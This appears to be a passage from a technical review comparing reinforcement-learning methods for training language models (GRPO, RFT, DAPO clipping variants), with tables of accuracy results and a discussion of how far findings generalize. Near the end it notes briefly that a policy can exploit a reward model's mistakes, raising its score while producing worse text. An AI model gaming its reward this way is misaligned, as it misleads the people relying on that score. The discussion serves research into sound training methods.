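The best evidence for an algorithm comes from a comparison in which the competing method was tuned more. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which generates many responses, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Both methods used the same prompts and answer-checking program. RFT's settings came from a search of 27 runs, while GRPO used an existing recipe without a search.

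The task was to filter and transform a range of whole numbers and then compute a result such as a count or a median. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model started at 67.3 percent accuracy. The table shows mean accuracy over three seeds for three sets of training prompts. The last set contains only problems that the starting model sometimes solved.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
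| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

Chaudhry registered the last comparison before training and added the other two after seeing the results. GRPO stayed 6.0 to 7.8 points ahead even when every RFT response cut off by the length limit was counted as right and every cut-off GRPO response as wrong. On problems harder than those in training, GRPO's responses hit the length limit too often for a clear result.

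Correct feedback was essential. With the same recipe, accuracy fell to 47.7 percent when rewards were random and was 63.7 percent when only format was rewarded, though each test had only one seed. GRPO mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the starting model solved 98 percent of 100 sampled problems, slightly more than the GRPO models.

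Two features of GRPO could explain the gain. It generates fresh responses from the current model at every step, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. RFT recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points when Chaudhry had it generate new responses in three rounds. GRPO generated new responses 300 times, so either feature could explain the rest of the gap.

PPO and TRPO are much more alike than GRPO and RFT are. Both collect fresh data, learn from good and bad actions, and limit each update. Engstrom and colleagues' result therefore applies to closely related update rules. It gives no reason to expect a method that only imitates its own early successes to keep up with one that continues to explore. Li's results are consistent with this. At 1.5 billion parameters, a token-level version of GRPO scored 58.0 percent and SFT scored 54.4 percent, each with a standard deviation of about 0.6 over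 three seeds. The GRPO version used about 12 times as many GPU-hours as SFT.

Even between similar update rules, one detail of the algorithm may matter. *Clipping Bottleneck* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) changed parts of DAPO and repeated each experiment three times:

| Change to DAPO | Peak accuracy on AIME 2024 (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | about 37 |
| Use rewards of 1 and −1 in place of normalized advantages | about 38 |
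| Multiply advantages by random factors from 0.8 to 1.2 | about 37 |
| Multiply ratios by such factors, but clip by the original ratio | about 40 |
| Multiply ratios by such factors before clipping | Training collapsed |

Randomly changing the size of the updates did no harm, but changing which tokens the clip discards ruined training. In Khatri and colleagues' terms, removing advantage normalization reduced the speed of training but did not lower its ceiling, and the model reached its peak at step 280 instead of step 140.

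The team traced the gain in the fourth row to tokens just outside the clip range. Their method gives these tokens a chance to keep their gradient by multiplying their ratios by random factors. With factors from 0.8 to 1.2 and an upper limit of 1.28, a ratio of 1.35 falls back inside the range 37 percent of the time, and a ratio above 1.6 never does. The team reports gains from this method on models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. In the diagnostic test, the collapse is stronger evidence than the 3-point gain, because that gain is about one extra problem on a 30-problem exam and peak scores favor runs that fluctuate.

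### What one model or one task leaves open

| Study | Models | Training task | Runs per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 4B and 8B | Mathematics | One seed listed |
| Li | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | Grade-school mathematics | 5 for the versions of DPO, fewer elsewhere |
| Khatri and colleagues | An 8B model and Llama-4 Scout | Mathematics, some programming | 3 for the final recipe |
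| Lian | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Countdown | No repeats reported |
| *Clipping Bottleneck* | Qwen, 7B to 30B | Mathematics | 3 in the diagnostic tests |
| Chaudhry | Qwen3, 4B | Computing with ranges of numbers | 3 |

Five of the six studies used only Qwen models. Liu and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for other model families, because pretraining differs. For example, if one family's pretraining included many worked solutions, its models might need less exploration and so benefit less from a raised clip limit.

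A study at one model size also can't show whether an algorithm is better in general or just suits small models. A study on one task can't show whether the model has learned to reason better or only to write answers in the expected format. Li's flexible scores and Chaudhry's format-only reward are easy ways to help tell these apart, and most comparisons could include them.

No study of language models has yet matched the design of the PPO and TRPO comparison, which was convincing because it tested both algorithms with each of two sets of code details and trained many agents for each combination. The closest study, by Wei and colleagues, mainly varied the batch size and the critic. A similar test of PPO and GRPO would give both the same normalization, token weights, clip limits and precision, tune each version separately, and repeat the runs at more than one batch size.

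### Checkable answers and human preferences

Nearly all of this evidence concerns rewards that a program can verify. All six studies in the table trained on problems with known answers. Li's DPO experiments use preference pairs, but these come from the model's own attempts at GSM8K, and no human chose between them. *Debate as Reward* is an exception because research ideas have no known correct answers, but its rewards come from a system of AI agents.

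The best direct tests of PPO's components in training on human preferences are still the older ones, such as Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison with a plain policy gradient. Li cites a 2025 benchmark by Spangher and colleagues that covers 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs, but only one model size.

The newer results may not carry over to training with a reward model, because a policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes. A higher ceiling on the reward model's score can therefore mean worse text, whereas on a mathematics test it means more correct answers. Liu, Khatri, Chaudhry and their colleagues all trained without the KL penalty that Zheng and colleagues had found critical for a stable chatbot. An algorithm that moves the policy faster could do better on mathematics but make the text worse when used with a reward model. A fair comparison on human preferences would therefore have to measure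 how far each policy moved from its starting model and have people judge the responses.
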